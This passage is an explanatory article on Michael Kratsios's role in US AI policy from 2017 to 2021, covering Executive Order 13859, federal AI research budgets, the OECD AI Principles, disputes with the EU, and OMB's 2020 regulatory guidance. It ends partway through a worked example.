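# Michael Kratsios and United States AI policy, 2017–2021: the American AI Initiative and light-touch regulation

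## Kratsios's office and the February 2019 executive order

Michael Kratsios worked on technology policy in the White House under President Donald Trump from March 2017 to January 2021, and returned in 2025 as the president's science adviser. During his first period there, the government issued its first executive order on AI, endorsed the OECD AI Principles (a non-binding international recommendation) and told federal agencies how to approach regulating the AI that private companies build and use. Kratsios argued for federal support of AI research and restraint in writing new rules.

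Kratsios worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP also coordinates research policy across agencies. It cannot regulate companies, so its influence depends on persuading the president and the agencies that can. The Chief Technology Officer of the United States (US CTO), an OSTP official, advises on technology policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more power over the agencies because it oversees their budgets and reviews their major regulations.

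An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president cannot use one to spend money that Congress has not provided, and a later president can revoke it.

Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has established its harms, on the ground that waiting for proof is too risky. Light-touch regulation relies on existing law, voluntary standards and guidance, and adds new rules only where someone has shown a specific need. For example, if a company started selling software that screens job applicants, a precautionary regulator might forbid its use until the company had shown it to be fair. A light-touch regulator would allow the sale, apply existing employment discrimination law, and write a new rule only if that law proved inadequate.

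### A nearly empty office

Kratsios had been chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before becoming deputy US CTO in March 2017. By the end of that month almost everyone else in the CTO's office had left. OSTP as a whole had no director, and Kratsios, its only political appointee, became its de facto leader. In November 2017 he was still hoping to hire fifteen people.

Kratsios was not yet CTO when Trump signed the February 2019 order, though many accounts call him the CTO who launched it. The White House's list *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* lists him as Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy in February and May 2019, and as CTO only from September. Trump nominated him as CTO in March 2019, the Senate confirmed him on August 1, and he took office the next day, almost six months after the order. From July 13, 2020, he was also acting under secretary of defense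 for research and engineering, and he held both jobs until the administration ended on January 20, 2021.

In the Trump administration's first year, outsiders saw little sign of an AI policy. China had published a national plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. In February 2018, the New York Times article *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (Metz, 2018) contrasted that plan with the silence in Washington. The contrast was more embarrassing because American policy papers from 2016, the Obama administration's last year, seemed to have prompted the Chinese plan.

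"Silent" was a slight exaggeration. In August 2017 Kratsios and the OMB director, Mick Mulvaney, had sent agencies a memorandum on research priorities. The Department of Energy Office of Science's slide deck *Overview of the American AI Initiative* (2019) quotes the research budget priorities for fiscal 2019, which already included machine learning and autonomous systems. But a line in a budget memorandum is not a national strategy, so the complaint was fair on that point.

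On May 10, 2018, the White House held a summit on AI for American industry with academics, heads of industrial research laboratories and executives from companies adopting AI. According to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People*, participants split into sessions on research, workforce development, regulatory barriers and uses in particular sectors. Kratsios told them "we cannot be passive" (Radu, 2018, *Which Countries Will Win the Global AI Race?*) and called for government, industry and universities to work together. He also promised the companies that the administration would not regulate AI heavily. That month the White House set up the Select Committee on AI within the National Science and Technology Council, through which the executive branch coordinates research policy. The February 2019 executive order gave the committee most of the coordinating work.

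### What the order required

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, the federal AI strategy. The text of the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) opens with five principles: the United States must

- drive technical breakthroughs in AI;
- develop technical standards and reduce barriers to safe testing and deployment;
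- train workers;
- foster public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy;
- promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI and keeps critical technology away from rivals.

The order then gives agencies six objectives for carrying out these aims: sustained research investment, better access to federal data and computing, fewer barriers to using AI, technical standards, training, and a plan to protect American technology. Only the objective on data and computing has no counterpart among the principles.

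The order required every agency that performs or funds research to treat AI as a research priority when preparing its budget, starting with fiscal 2020, which began on October 1, 2019. Once Congress had passed an agency's appropriation, the agency had 90 days to identify the programs the priority covered and estimate what it would spend on each. Agencies sent these reports to OMB and OSTP through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. The reporting requirement had lasting effects because it produced the first consistent count of federal AI research funding.

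The order also required agencies to review their data and models for material they could open to outside researchers, improve their inventories so that people could find it, and weigh the privacy and security risks of releasing it. Those risks include what the order calls "association or compilation", where harmless datasets become revealing when combined. The heads of six departments and agencies, including Defense, Energy and NASA, had to give AI work priority on their high-performance computers.

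The light-touch policy began in Section 6, which required OMB, working with OSTP and two White House policy councils, to write a memorandum guiding agencies on the regulation of AI. The memorandum had to advance American innovation "while upholding civil liberties, privacy, and American values", and had to consider ways of reducing barriers to the use of AI. Trump left OMB to decide what to do when those aims conflicted. OMB had to publish a draft for comment. Each agency with relevant regulatory powers then had 180 days to review those powers and submit an agency AI plan showing how it would act consistently with the memorandum. Section 6 also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to plan how the government would take part in developing AI standards.

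The order's workforce provisions required agencies that award educational grants to consider AI a priority in existing fellowships, support for early-career faculty, and scholarships tied to government service, with preference for American citizens where the law allowed. The president's national security adviser was to organize a separate action plan for protecting technology, under a presidential memorandum signed the same day, and could classify all or part of it.

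Most of the one-off tasks had dates attached, counted from February 11:

| Due | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2019 | OMB | Ask the public which federal data and models would help AI research; investigate barriers to their use with the Select Committee |
| May 12, 2019 | Select Committee | Recommend education and workforce measures |
| June 11, 2019 | OMB | Update guidance on agencies' data and source code inventories |
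| June 11, 2019 | National security adviser, with OSTP | Give the president a plan for protecting AI technology |
| August 10, 2019 | OMB, with OSTP and the policy councils | Issue the memorandum on regulation |
| August 10, 2019 | NIST | Issue the plan on technical standards |
| August 10, 2019 | Select Committee, with the General Services Administration | Report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research |
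| 180 days after OMB's memorandum | Agencies with regulatory powers | Submit agency AI plans |

The order does not mention the US CTO. Kratsios led the initiative from inside OSTP and spoke at a launch event in Washington on February 28, but formal responsibility lay with OMB, the Select Committee and the heads of agencies.

### What the order could not do

The order contains no spending figure. Agencies had to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", which each could interpret for itself. Trump also could not use the order to give regulators powers that Congress had not granted. The closing section makes everything "subject to the availability of appropriations" and denies outsiders any right to enforce the order in court, so a late agency risked little more than the White House's displeasure. OMB itself finished its memorandum, M-21-06, in November 2020, fifteen months late.

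The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including core research, prototypes, applications, supporting systems and data. This is circular, since an official has to know what AI is before adding up the investments in it. The definition makes some sense as a bookkeeping instruction to budget staff to count data infrastructure as well as algorithms, but it is nearly useless for regulation. A transport regulator could not use it to decide whether a private company's braking system counts as AI, because that system is not a federal investment.

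The order was short of both money and detail. Its defenders said that it was a set of assignments and that the substance would come in the documents listed above. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it meant that in February 2019 nobody could know what the regulatory policy would be. As for money, the White House later pointed to the fiscal 2021 budget request as proof that agencies had prioritized AI as the order asked.

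*U.S. Looks to Boost Non-Military AI Research* (Radu, 2019) reported in September 2019 that experts considered spending of about $1 billion a year too little to preserve the American lead over China. Kratsios had answered this kind of criticism two weeks earlier in a speech, *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (2019). He argued that comparisons with Chinese spending were "apples to oranges" because American figures are annual, cover only research, and exclude the "aspirational expenditures" he saw elsewhere. He also said that American leadership was "about more than R&D dollars" and that the largest American technology companies had outspent their foreign counterparts on AI research roughly six to one over the past year.

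The accounting point is sound, but the corporate figures are less persuasive as a reply. Companies mostly fund work they expect to profit from, and the critics were asking whether the government funded enough of the rest.

### The research money

In the same speech, on September 10, 2019, Kratsios announced the first agency-by-agency figures for civilian AI research; defense figures were not public. The civilian figures appeared in a budget supplement by NITRD (2019), which put the request for fiscal 2020 at $973.5 million. Half of that, $487.6 million, was for the National Science Foundation (NSF), followed by $202.5 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and $119.5 million for the Department of Energy's Office of Science. About two thirds of the total was for research mainly about AI, and the rest was for AI work within fields such as robotics and data management.

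Kratsios compared this with 2016, when the government had spent about $1 billion on AI research, including defense. Now, he said, civilian research alone came to nearly $1 billion, and visible Pentagon programs to nearly another billion. MeriTalk, a trade news site, reported that he repeated the claim the following week, saying the total had doubled since 2016.

The comparison is weak. NITRD had developed a new counting method for the 2019 supplement, with a new definition of AI, and stated there that the results were "not comparable to any prior-year reports of AI investments". Federal Budget IQ (2019), a budget analysis service, noted that fiscal 2020 was the first year for which agencies had supplied such data. Kratsios was also comparing a request to Congress with money already spent.

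The defense half is even less well supported. Kratsios said it came from the research agency DARPA, the Joint AI Center and Project Maven, a program applying AI to military imagery. Figures the White House gave the next year imply about $409 million for DARPA and $242 million for the Joint AI Center in fiscal 2020. That leaves about $300 million for Project Maven and anything else he was counting. The Joint AI Center's main job was to get AI into use across the military, which most people would not call research. Federal spending on AI probably rose after 2016, but these numbers are not enough to show that it doubled.

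NITRD's supplement also gave three years of figures for research mainly about AI, which provide a fairer test. Agencies spent $560.3 million on it in fiscal 2018 and expected to spend $644.2 million in 2019. For 2020, the first budget the order covered, the administration asked for $654.4 million, an increase of 1.6 percent. NIH's share of this category would have fallen by about a seventh. The 2020 budget would have cut federal computing research overall, so holding AI roughly level gave it some priority, though not a large increase.

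The larger increase came a year later, when NITRD's supplement for fiscal 2021 reported a civilian AI request of $1,502.5 million. It also reported that the administration had decided to double civilian research funding for AI and quantum information science by fiscal 2022. NITRD described the AI request as 54 percent higher than the previous one. It was 34 percent higher than what agencies had actually received for 2020. The supplement for fiscal 2022 (NITRD, 2021) covers what happened next.

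| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 1,114.6 |
| 2020 | 973.5 | 1,118.3 | 1,426.0 |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | 1,534.4 | – |
| 2022 (Biden's request) | 1,670.2 | – | – |

*Civilian AI research in millions of dollars, without pandemic supplements. A dash marks a figure that the three supplements do not give.*

By these figures, Congress provided 15 percent more than Trump requested for 2020 and 2 percent more for 2021. But the enacted totals are sums of what agencies estimated they would spend on AI out of much broader appropriations, so they change when an agency revises what it counts as AI. The 2020 total grew by more than $300 million between the enacted and actual columns, and NIH, NSF and the Department of Agriculture's research grants account for nearly all of the growth. Some of that growth may be money that agencies redirected to AI during the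 year, and some is probably existing spending that they relabeled as AI.

The 2021 total was close to Trump's request, but the money was distributed differently among agencies. Trump had asked for $831.2 million for AI research at NSF, the centerpiece of the request, but the enacted figure was $582.0 million, slightly less than NSF had spent the year before. NIH made up much of the shortfall, reporting $333.6 million against a request of $176.8 million.

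It is hard to say whether civilian AI funding ever doubled as planned. Doubling the 2020 request would have meant about $1.95 billion. Trump had left office before the 2022 budget, and Joe Biden's request was only 72 percent above the 2020 request. NITRD later reported actual spending of $2.9 billion for 2022, but that total includes some defense offices.

Some of the money went to the National AI Research Institutes, university-based centers on subjects from machine learning theory to farming. NSF and the Department of Agriculture started the first seven in 2020, at a cost of $33.6 million that year, and eleven more followed in 2021. NITRD traces its annual reports on AI research spending to the 2019 order, and the reports continued at least through the budget request for fiscal 2025.

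### NIST's standards plan

NIST released its plan for federal engagement in AI standards in August 2019, the month it was due. A technical standard is an agreed specification or test method, such as a common way to measure how often a system fails when its inputs are slightly altered. Because industry bodies write most such standards and companies generally adopt them by choice, the order asked NIST to plan how the government would participate. NIST had to consult companies, universities and civil society groups, and identify which AI standards the government most needed, which standards bodies agencies should join in order to lead, and what opportunities and obstacles American leadership faced. Kratsios presented the plan as a step toward AI that is "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". He grouped it with the coming guidance on regulation, under the initiative's aim of removing barriers to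 innovation.

That placement makes sense on the light-touch view. If regulators hold back from new rules, somebody still has to work out what a safe or accurate system looks like and how to test for it, and voluntary standards are the main alternative. The placement also makes the approach depend heavily on a small agency. NITRD recorded a request of $52.7 million for AI research at NIST in fiscal 2021, nearly double the year before, but the enacted figure was $31.8 million.

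## The OECD AI Principles and the argument against precautionary rules

While NIST worked on its standards plan, American officials were also negotiating the OECD AI Principles, which the United States and 41 other countries adopted on May 22, 2019. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies and writes common guidelines for them. The adopting countries were its 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (OECD, 2019).

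The principles are not binding because they are a Recommendation. OECD Decisions bind member countries, but the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is only a political commitment, which adherents are expected to do their best to implement. Non-binding documents can still influence law. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines were not binding either, and the EU later built on them for its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019).

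The text contains five values-based principles, mainly for the organizations and people who build or operate AI, followed by five policy recommendations for governments.

| OECD provision, 2019 | Main content | Closest match in the February 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| **Principles** | | |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Benefits for people and the planet; less inequality | None on inequality or the environment |
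| Human-centred values and fairness | Human rights, privacy, non-discrimination, labor rights | Civil liberties and privacy |
| Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI; letting them challenge harmful decisions | No duty to explain decisions |
| Robustness, security and safety | Traceable data and decisions; continuous risk management | NIST's work on standards |
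| Accountability | Responsibility for systems working properly | No general duty on companies |
| **Recommendations** | | |
| Research and development | Long-term public investment | AI priority in research budgets |
| Digital ecosystem | Infrastructure and safe data sharing | Access to federal data and computing |
| Enabling policy environment | Controlled testing; review of existing rules | Fewer barriers; OMB's memorandum |
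| Human capacity and labor market | Training; support for displaced workers | Training only |
| International cooperation | Shared knowledge, standards and measurements | Standards and open markets |

The order therefore matches the recommendations well but the principles only in part. The White House named removing barriers, long-term research, workforce training and public trust as priorities that the OECD text shared with the American AI Initiative. Three of those four come from the recommendations. The order also aims to keep critical technology away from rivals, which the OECD text does not mention. The OECD's expert group held its last meeting in February 2019, the month Trump signed the order, so the overlap does not prove American influence.

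### Why the United States signed

The endorsement surprised some people, because Trump was pulling out of other international agreements. An OECD official told the National Observer that the United States wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology, and worried that Europe had been setting the global rules since the GDPR. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital policy division, said the Americans had compromised throughout the negotiations.

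Fiona Alexander, an official at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained the American government's reasoning in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019). She wrote that the OECD's members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation, which made it a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda". In the *Fortune* article *Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pressman and Lashinsky considered the principles vague but thought joining was better than staying out.

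Signing created no legal duties, and it gave American officials a say in a text that other governments might later use when drafting laws. Soon afterwards, in June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the text. This widened its reach, but Kratsios had presented the principles as something that set democracies apart from authoritarian states, and China's support made them less useful for that purpose.

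### The argument Kratsios made in Paris

Kratsios announced American support in a speech at the OECD, almost certainly on May 21. The White House list of speeches dates it May 22, but Kratsios told the audience that the countries would unveil the principles "tomorrow". The National Observer has a photograph of him arriving at OECD headquarters on May 21, and OSTP posted a close paraphrase of the speech on Twitter that day. LittleSis, a database about powerful people, reproduces the full text but misdates it to May 2020. The White House archive quotes a passage that matches this copy.

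The speech contains an argument against precautionary regulation in four steps:

1. A rush to impose burdensome rules suppresses useful technology, including uses that nobody can yet foresee. Kratsios's example was the early cellphone, which people expected to use only for calls.
2. Countries that regulate this way give up their competitive edge to authoritarian governments.
3. Policy should be in proportion to AI's actual effects, "not based on fear, but rather on facts and clear evidence".
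4. Governments can gather that evidence only if they "allow innovation in the first place".

The effect is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule.

The first step is true almost by definition, because Kratsios was talking about "onerous and duplicative" regulations, which hardly anyone defends. It is harder to argue against modest early rules. The cellphone example also applies to harms, because people who cannot foresee a technology's benefits probably cannot foresee all its harms either. And some rules may encourage adoption, since people are reluctant to use systems they distrust. The OECD text treats trustworthiness as a key factor in adoption.

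The second step depends on what a rule restricts. A limit on building AI systems might slow American research, but a rule that employers must tell applicants when software screens them would do very little to help China. Kratsios gave no example of a rule that had caused one country to lose its lead to another.

Policy should rest on evidence, but that evidence can include laboratory tests, near misses and experience with similar technologies, as well as records of people already hurt. The fourth step is the weakest for this reason. Kratsios treated inventing a product and releasing it as one activity. Drug companies can invent what they like, but they have to run trials before selling it, and the trials produce the evidence. The OECD recommendations include a milder version of this idea, suggesting that governments consider "a controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested".

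Facial recognition is a useful test of the argument against precautionary rules. In December 2019, VentureBeat reported that NIST had run facial recognition software on photographs and found that many systems falsely identified Asian or African people 10 to 100 times more often than white people. Kratsios was partly right, because companies had to be free to build the software before NIST could test it, but NIST could find these errors without anyone being wrongly arrested.

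### Harms that are hidden, permanent or unchosen

Waiting for evidence works badly when harms are hard to observe. Someone misidentified by a camera sees one mistake and cannot tell that the software makes it far more often for one group. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. If regulators wait for complaints in such cases, they may wait for years and wrongly conclude that the software is safe. A rule adopted before there is evidence of harm can produce that evidence. Illinois, for example, passed a law requiring businesses to share details about their use of AI in online job interviews.

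Evidence of irreversible harm may arrive too late. A car crash is permanent for its victims, but engineers can study it and fix the next car, so society can learn by trial and error. That method fails if a single accident could do large-scale damage that nobody could repair. Kratsios made no exception for such cases in Paris.

Kratsios also did not address in the speech who bears the risk. He described benefits for patients, older people and anyone rescue drones might find. Someone whom police stop because of a false match never agreed to take part and may get nothing from the system. Showing that total benefits exceed total harms does not settle whether it is acceptable to put that person at risk.

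Defenders of light-touch regulation have a good reply, which is that delay causes the same kinds of harm. A patient who dies because a diagnostic tool arrived two years late has suffered irreversible harm, did not choose the delay, and will not appear in any statistics about it. The Institute of International and European Affairs, an Irish think tank, raised a similar concern about European plans in *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020). It warned that high-risk sectors might be slow to adopt AI that was safer than people unless regulators had a way of judging uses where some harm was inevitable. Regulators could also still rely on existing law.

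The reply is a strong argument against bans and long approval procedures, but a much weaker one against cheap requirements to test systems, keep records or disclose their use. Such requirements cause little delay and help officials enforce the existing law that light-touch regulation depends on. Kratsios's argument therefore works best where the harms are visible and fixable, the people harmed chose to use the product, and the field already has a capable regulator.

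### Did the principles call for a light touch?

Kratsios told his Paris audience that the OECD text called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", but neither "flexible" nor "light touch" appears in the 2019 text. His reading had some basis, since under the text governments should help AI move quickly from research to use and adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

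The five principles are more demanding. People harmed by an AI decision should be able to challenge it, using easily understood information about how the system reached it. Developers and operators should be able to trace the data and decisions involved, and should manage risks at every stage of a system's life. Systems should remain safe under "foreseeable use or misuse", which requires anticipating harms.

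These provisions do not require legislation. They apply to "AI actors", meaning those who build or run the systems, and phrases such as "appropriate to the context" are open to interpretation. A government could leave everything to voluntary practice, as Kratsios preferred, or write the same demands into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also backed the principles and soon proposed binding rules. Kratsios's reading was selective but consistent with the text. When the OECD revised the principles in 2024, it added language closer to his view, recommending "outcome-based approaches that provide flexibility". The revision also said that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

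### From Lisbon to the appeal to Europe

Kratsios repeatedly named China on November 7, 2019, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, which he had not done in Paris. According to MeriTalk (2019), he praised a "light-touch" approach, rejected "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations", and asked Europe to join the United States against Chinese control of technology. He said countries did not have to choose between new technology and "our moral compass", and that the United States was developing national standards and guidance on explainability and safety.

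Kratsios's case against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei was itself partly precautionary. According to Multichannel News' *Kratsios* (2019), he cited news reports that data from the African Union's Huawei-equipped system had gone to Beijing every night for five years. But he also argued that Chinese law could compel Huawei to cooperate anywhere, and that allies should act before it built their networks, which meant not waiting for proof of harm in each country. One can defend treating Huawei differently from AI, because a hostile government may exploit a weakness on purpose. Still, he accepted early restrictions when he thought the danger serious enough.

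In January 2020 the White House published draft principles for American regulators. In *AI That Reflects American Values*, an op-ed for Bloomberg, Kratsios (2020) again called the choice between technology and morality a false one. OSTP urged Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models". Kratsios, who had met the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager in November, encouraged Europe to use the American principles as a framework.

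The IAPP's *U.S. advises EU to avoid heavy regulation of AI* summarized the request as a call to hold off on heavy regulation until officials had assessed risks, costs and benefits. This is a better standard than the one in the Paris speech, because officials can assess a risk before anyone has been hurt. Knight's *Wired* article *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* (2020) warned that the principles might deter regulation at a time when many people thought it increasingly necessary.

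An administration official told reporters that local bans on facial recognition were an example of overregulation, because civil servants might break the law by unlocking their government phones. That drafting problem is real, but a city could solve it with an exemption, so the example does not show that banning police use of the technology is a mistake.

Vestager was not persuaded. On January 27 she told members of the European Parliament that facial recognition could threaten data protection and the right to assemble, according to Competition Policy International's *Vestager Wants "Particularly High" AI Standards*. Competition Policy International also reported that she had earlier promised to be "very careful not to over-regulate" but had added that "you have to act fast".

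### The European white paper

The European Commission published its proposals on February 19, 2020, in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation document that aimed to promote AI and control its risks. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion of investment in AI a year. It noted that Europe had invested about €3.2 billion in 2016, compared with €12.1 billion in North America.

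It proposed reserving new mandatory requirements for high-risk uses. As Mondaq explained, a use had to meet two conditions: it had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, and the use itself had to be risky, for example because it could injure someone or affect their legal rights. Software for booking hospital appointments would meet only the first condition. Some uses, including recruitment and facial recognition, could count as high-risk in any sector, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2020).

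High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and might have to pass an official assessment. Providers of other systems could join a voluntary scheme.

Kratsios responded the next day at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy* (2020) quotes him as saying the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket AI-powered technologies" as high-risk or not. He preferred a spectrum, with heavy scrutiny for some technologies and little or none for many others. He said rules for a drone should differ from rules for medical diagnostics.

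Kratsios's criticism was fair for the high-risk category, where very different products might face the same list of requirements. But the Commission proposed to sort particular uses, partly by sector, which is close to the "risk-based and use-based and sector-specific" model he recommended. His complaint had also changed since Paris. A spectrum with heavy scrutiny at one end requires officials to rank risks in advance, so he now disagreed with Europe mainly about how finely to rank them.

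Industry analysts whom Nextgov interviewed were not convinced. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software trade association, said it was too early to know whether the two sides would diverge, and that the Commission's categories "aren't unusual buckets", since American regulators already had special procedures for software in medical devices. He said this even though his members had an interest in light regulation. Agustin Huerta of the software company Globant thought the American approach focused too much on leading the industry and too little on protecting citizens from bias.

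In Europe, Hoffmann's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence (cepPolicyBrief on White Paper COM(2020) 65)* argued that confining mandatory requirements to high-risk uses avoided the negative effects of strict regulation. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, preferred the White House's approach and strongly endorsed it (Razis, 2020).

### The Global Partnership on AI

Despite this dispute, the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) three months later. This new international body brings governments and outside experts together but cannot make binding rules. It grew out of plans that Canada and France announced in late 2018 for a group of experts modeled on the UN's climate panel. At a meeting led by the United States on May 28, 2020, technology ministers from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, agreed to launch GPAI.

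Kratsios gave the official reason in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed the day before. In the excerpt the White House published as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that China had reportedly used AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and he accused it of assigning people color codes that determined who had to quarantine. He argued that democracies should shape AI around fundamental rights and shared values.

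That explains why he wanted democracies to cooperate, but not why they needed another body a year after adopting the OECD principles. The United States probably joined partly because Canada and France had already started the project, and joining let it influence the work without accepting any rules. The United States also held the G7 presidency that year, which let it present the launch as its own achievement. GPAI later combined with the OECD's AI work in what the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024) calls an integrated partnership.

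## The 2020 guidance on regulating AI applications

The principles that Kratsios offered Europe in January 2020 came from OMB's draft memorandum on regulating AI, which section 6 of the February 2019 order had required. OSTP released the draft on January 7. OMB's *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020), published on January 13, gave the public until March 13 to respond. OMB issued the final version, M-21-06, on November 17, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the election.

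Russell Vought, who headed OMB, is named on both the draft *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) and the final text, which he signed under the same title. OSTP's formal role in the work belonged to its director, Kelvin Droegemeier, and neither version credits individual drafters, so it is unclear how much of the wording came from Kratsios.

Kratsios briefed reporters on January 6 with his deputy, Lynne Parker, and wrote the op-ed that introduced the principles. According to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Principles Issued by White House* (2020), he argued that consistent principles would give companies clarity and help agencies issue regulations "at a good clip and speed".

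MIT Technology Review reported early on that agencies would have to send OSTP a memorandum explaining how each proposed AI rule satisfied the principles, although OSTP could not veto a rule. R. David Edelman of MIT called this a "regulatory sieve" and thought it a reasonable form of quality control. Neither version of the guidance contains this requirement. OMB relied on its own Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews agencies' significant draft rules under a 1993 executive order. OIRA can send a rule back, so it had much more power over agencies than OSTP did.

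### What the memorandum covered

M-21-06 applies to AI that people develop and use outside the federal government. Multichannel News reported in *CES 2020* (2020) that the principles would govern rules such as those for drones and AI medical devices, but not uses such as facial recognition by police.

Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on December 3, 2020, covered the federal government's own use of AI. It set nine principles for agencies, including that their AI should be lawful, accurate, secure and regularly monitored, but exempted defense and national security systems. It also required agencies to list their non-classified uses of AI every year. A coalition led by the ACLU (2025) cited this requirement when it asked the second Trump administration to keep AI safeguards.

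OMB focused on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to perform tasks in a particular domain by extracting information from data. Its draft explicitly excluded "strong" or "general" AI, which it described as AI that might be conscious, match people across many domains, or improve its own general abilities. OMB deleted that exclusion from the final text but kept the focus on narrow AI. A chatbot that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions does not fit this scope well. An agency could still apply the guidance to one use of the chatbot, such as medical advice, but the guidance contains little about the underlying model.

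### What changed between the draft and the final text

| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulators | Not mentioned | Included by name |
| Targeted rules | Not mentioned in the warning against precaution | Could help American companies compete |
| AI that lowers risk | Compare AI with what it replaces | Adds a presumption that rules should permit it |
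| Reason for a rule | Explain the need | Show a "clear public policy need" |
| Form of a rule | Flexible and performance-based | Also technology neutral, with no mandates that would harm innovation |
| Public participation | Agencies "should" provide for it | Agencies "must" provide for it |
| Disclosure | May include saying when AI is in use | Agencies may require it to protect informed choice |
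| Training data | Must be good enough for the intended use | Sentence deleted |
| Non-regulatory tools | Three | Four |

Independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, have more freedom from the president than ordinary departments. White House officials had expected them to follow the draft voluntarily. The final guidance made this expectation clearer by addressing them directly, but OMB had few ways to enforce it because in 2020 these regulators did not have to submit their rules to OIRA.

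Several changes match requests from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB* (2020), had asked OMB to promote the guidance to independent agencies, require a "clear public policy need" and favor technology-neutral rules. It also objected to "guarantee" in a passage about making systems resilient, and OMB replaced the word. Google (2020) had asked agencies to compare the risks of using and not using an AI application, and OMB strengthened that comparison.

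Other commenters may have made the same requests, so these matches do not prove that the Chamber influenced OMB. OMB also rejected one of the Chamber's main objections. The draft had told agencies to consider whether AI could help established companies shut out competitors, and the Chamber thought this instruction was premature. OMB kept the passage and added that agencies relying on industry standards must not entrench established companies.

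The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, got less of what it wanted. EPIC (2020) asked OMB to cover government uses, prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring" (rating a person with a single all-purpose score), and require transparency in automated decisions about people. OMB adopted neither the prohibitions nor the wider scope. Its new language on disclosure only partly met the transparency request, because it allows agencies to require disclosure but does not oblige them to.

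### The ten principles

| What a regulator has to do | Principles | Main instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide openly and on good evidence | Public participation; scientific integrity and information quality; interagency coordination | Hear from the public at every stage; explain an application's strengths, weaknesses and biases; share experience with other agencies |
| Weigh the effects | Risk assessment and management; benefits and costs | Decide which risks are acceptable; compare AI with what it replaces; consider who gains and who loses |
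| Keep rules adaptable | Flexibility | Specify results instead of technical designs |
| Look for particular harms | Public trust; fairness and non-discrimination; disclosure and transparency; safety and security | Consider privacy, discriminatory outcomes, whether people know they are dealing with AI, and malicious use |

Unlike the OECD principles, OMB's apply to regulators, so a company cannot violate them. A biased hiring system might break employment law, but M-21-06 imposes a duty only on the agency, which must consider bias when it decides what to do about such systems.

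The flexibility principle is the most specific about what a rule should look like. A performance-based rule might require an automated car to stop within a certain distance, while a design-based rule would specify which sensors to install. OMB expected design-based rules to fail in most cases because the technology would change too quickly. It called targeted conformity assessment "essential" to the performance-based approach. Such an assessment checks that a product has the characteristics a rule requires. Calling it essential was a significant concession, since some checks could take place before a product goes on sale.

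### How an agency was supposed to decide

OMB did not set out a single numbered procedure, but the main text and Appendix A, on rulemaking, together give an order of decision.

1. **Is there a need?** The agency identifies the problem. It might be a market failure, such as buyers who cannot judge a product's quality, or a threat to privacy, civil liberties or national security.
2. **Does existing law suffice?** The agency looks at federal, state and local rules, and at what private parties might do without a new one.
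3. **Would a non-regulatory tool do?** OMB listed four: guidance for a particular sector; pilot programs, which can include waivers from existing rules; voluntary standards written by industry and other groups; and voluntary frameworks, such as guides to managing risk.
4. **Do the benefits of a rule exceed its costs?** The agency compares alternatives, with the existing system as the baseline. It puts effects into money and physical units, such as accidents avoided, and describes in words what it cannot measure.

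In the fourth step, agencies had to consider fairness, human dignity and privacy even when they could not assign these a monetary value. They could also repeal an old rule if they concluded that it was blocking useful AI.

Most of this was standard practice. Agencies had weighed the costs and benefits of significant rules for decades, and OMB had published detailed instructions for doing so in 2003. M-21-06 added the presumption in favor of AI that lowers risk and an instruction to assess how a rule would affect AI innovation and growth.

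### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that diagnoses a disease from scans, and a regulator compares the software with clinicians on 10,000 patients in two groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Patients | Clinicians' errors | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 400 (5%) |
| Group B | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 300 (15%) |
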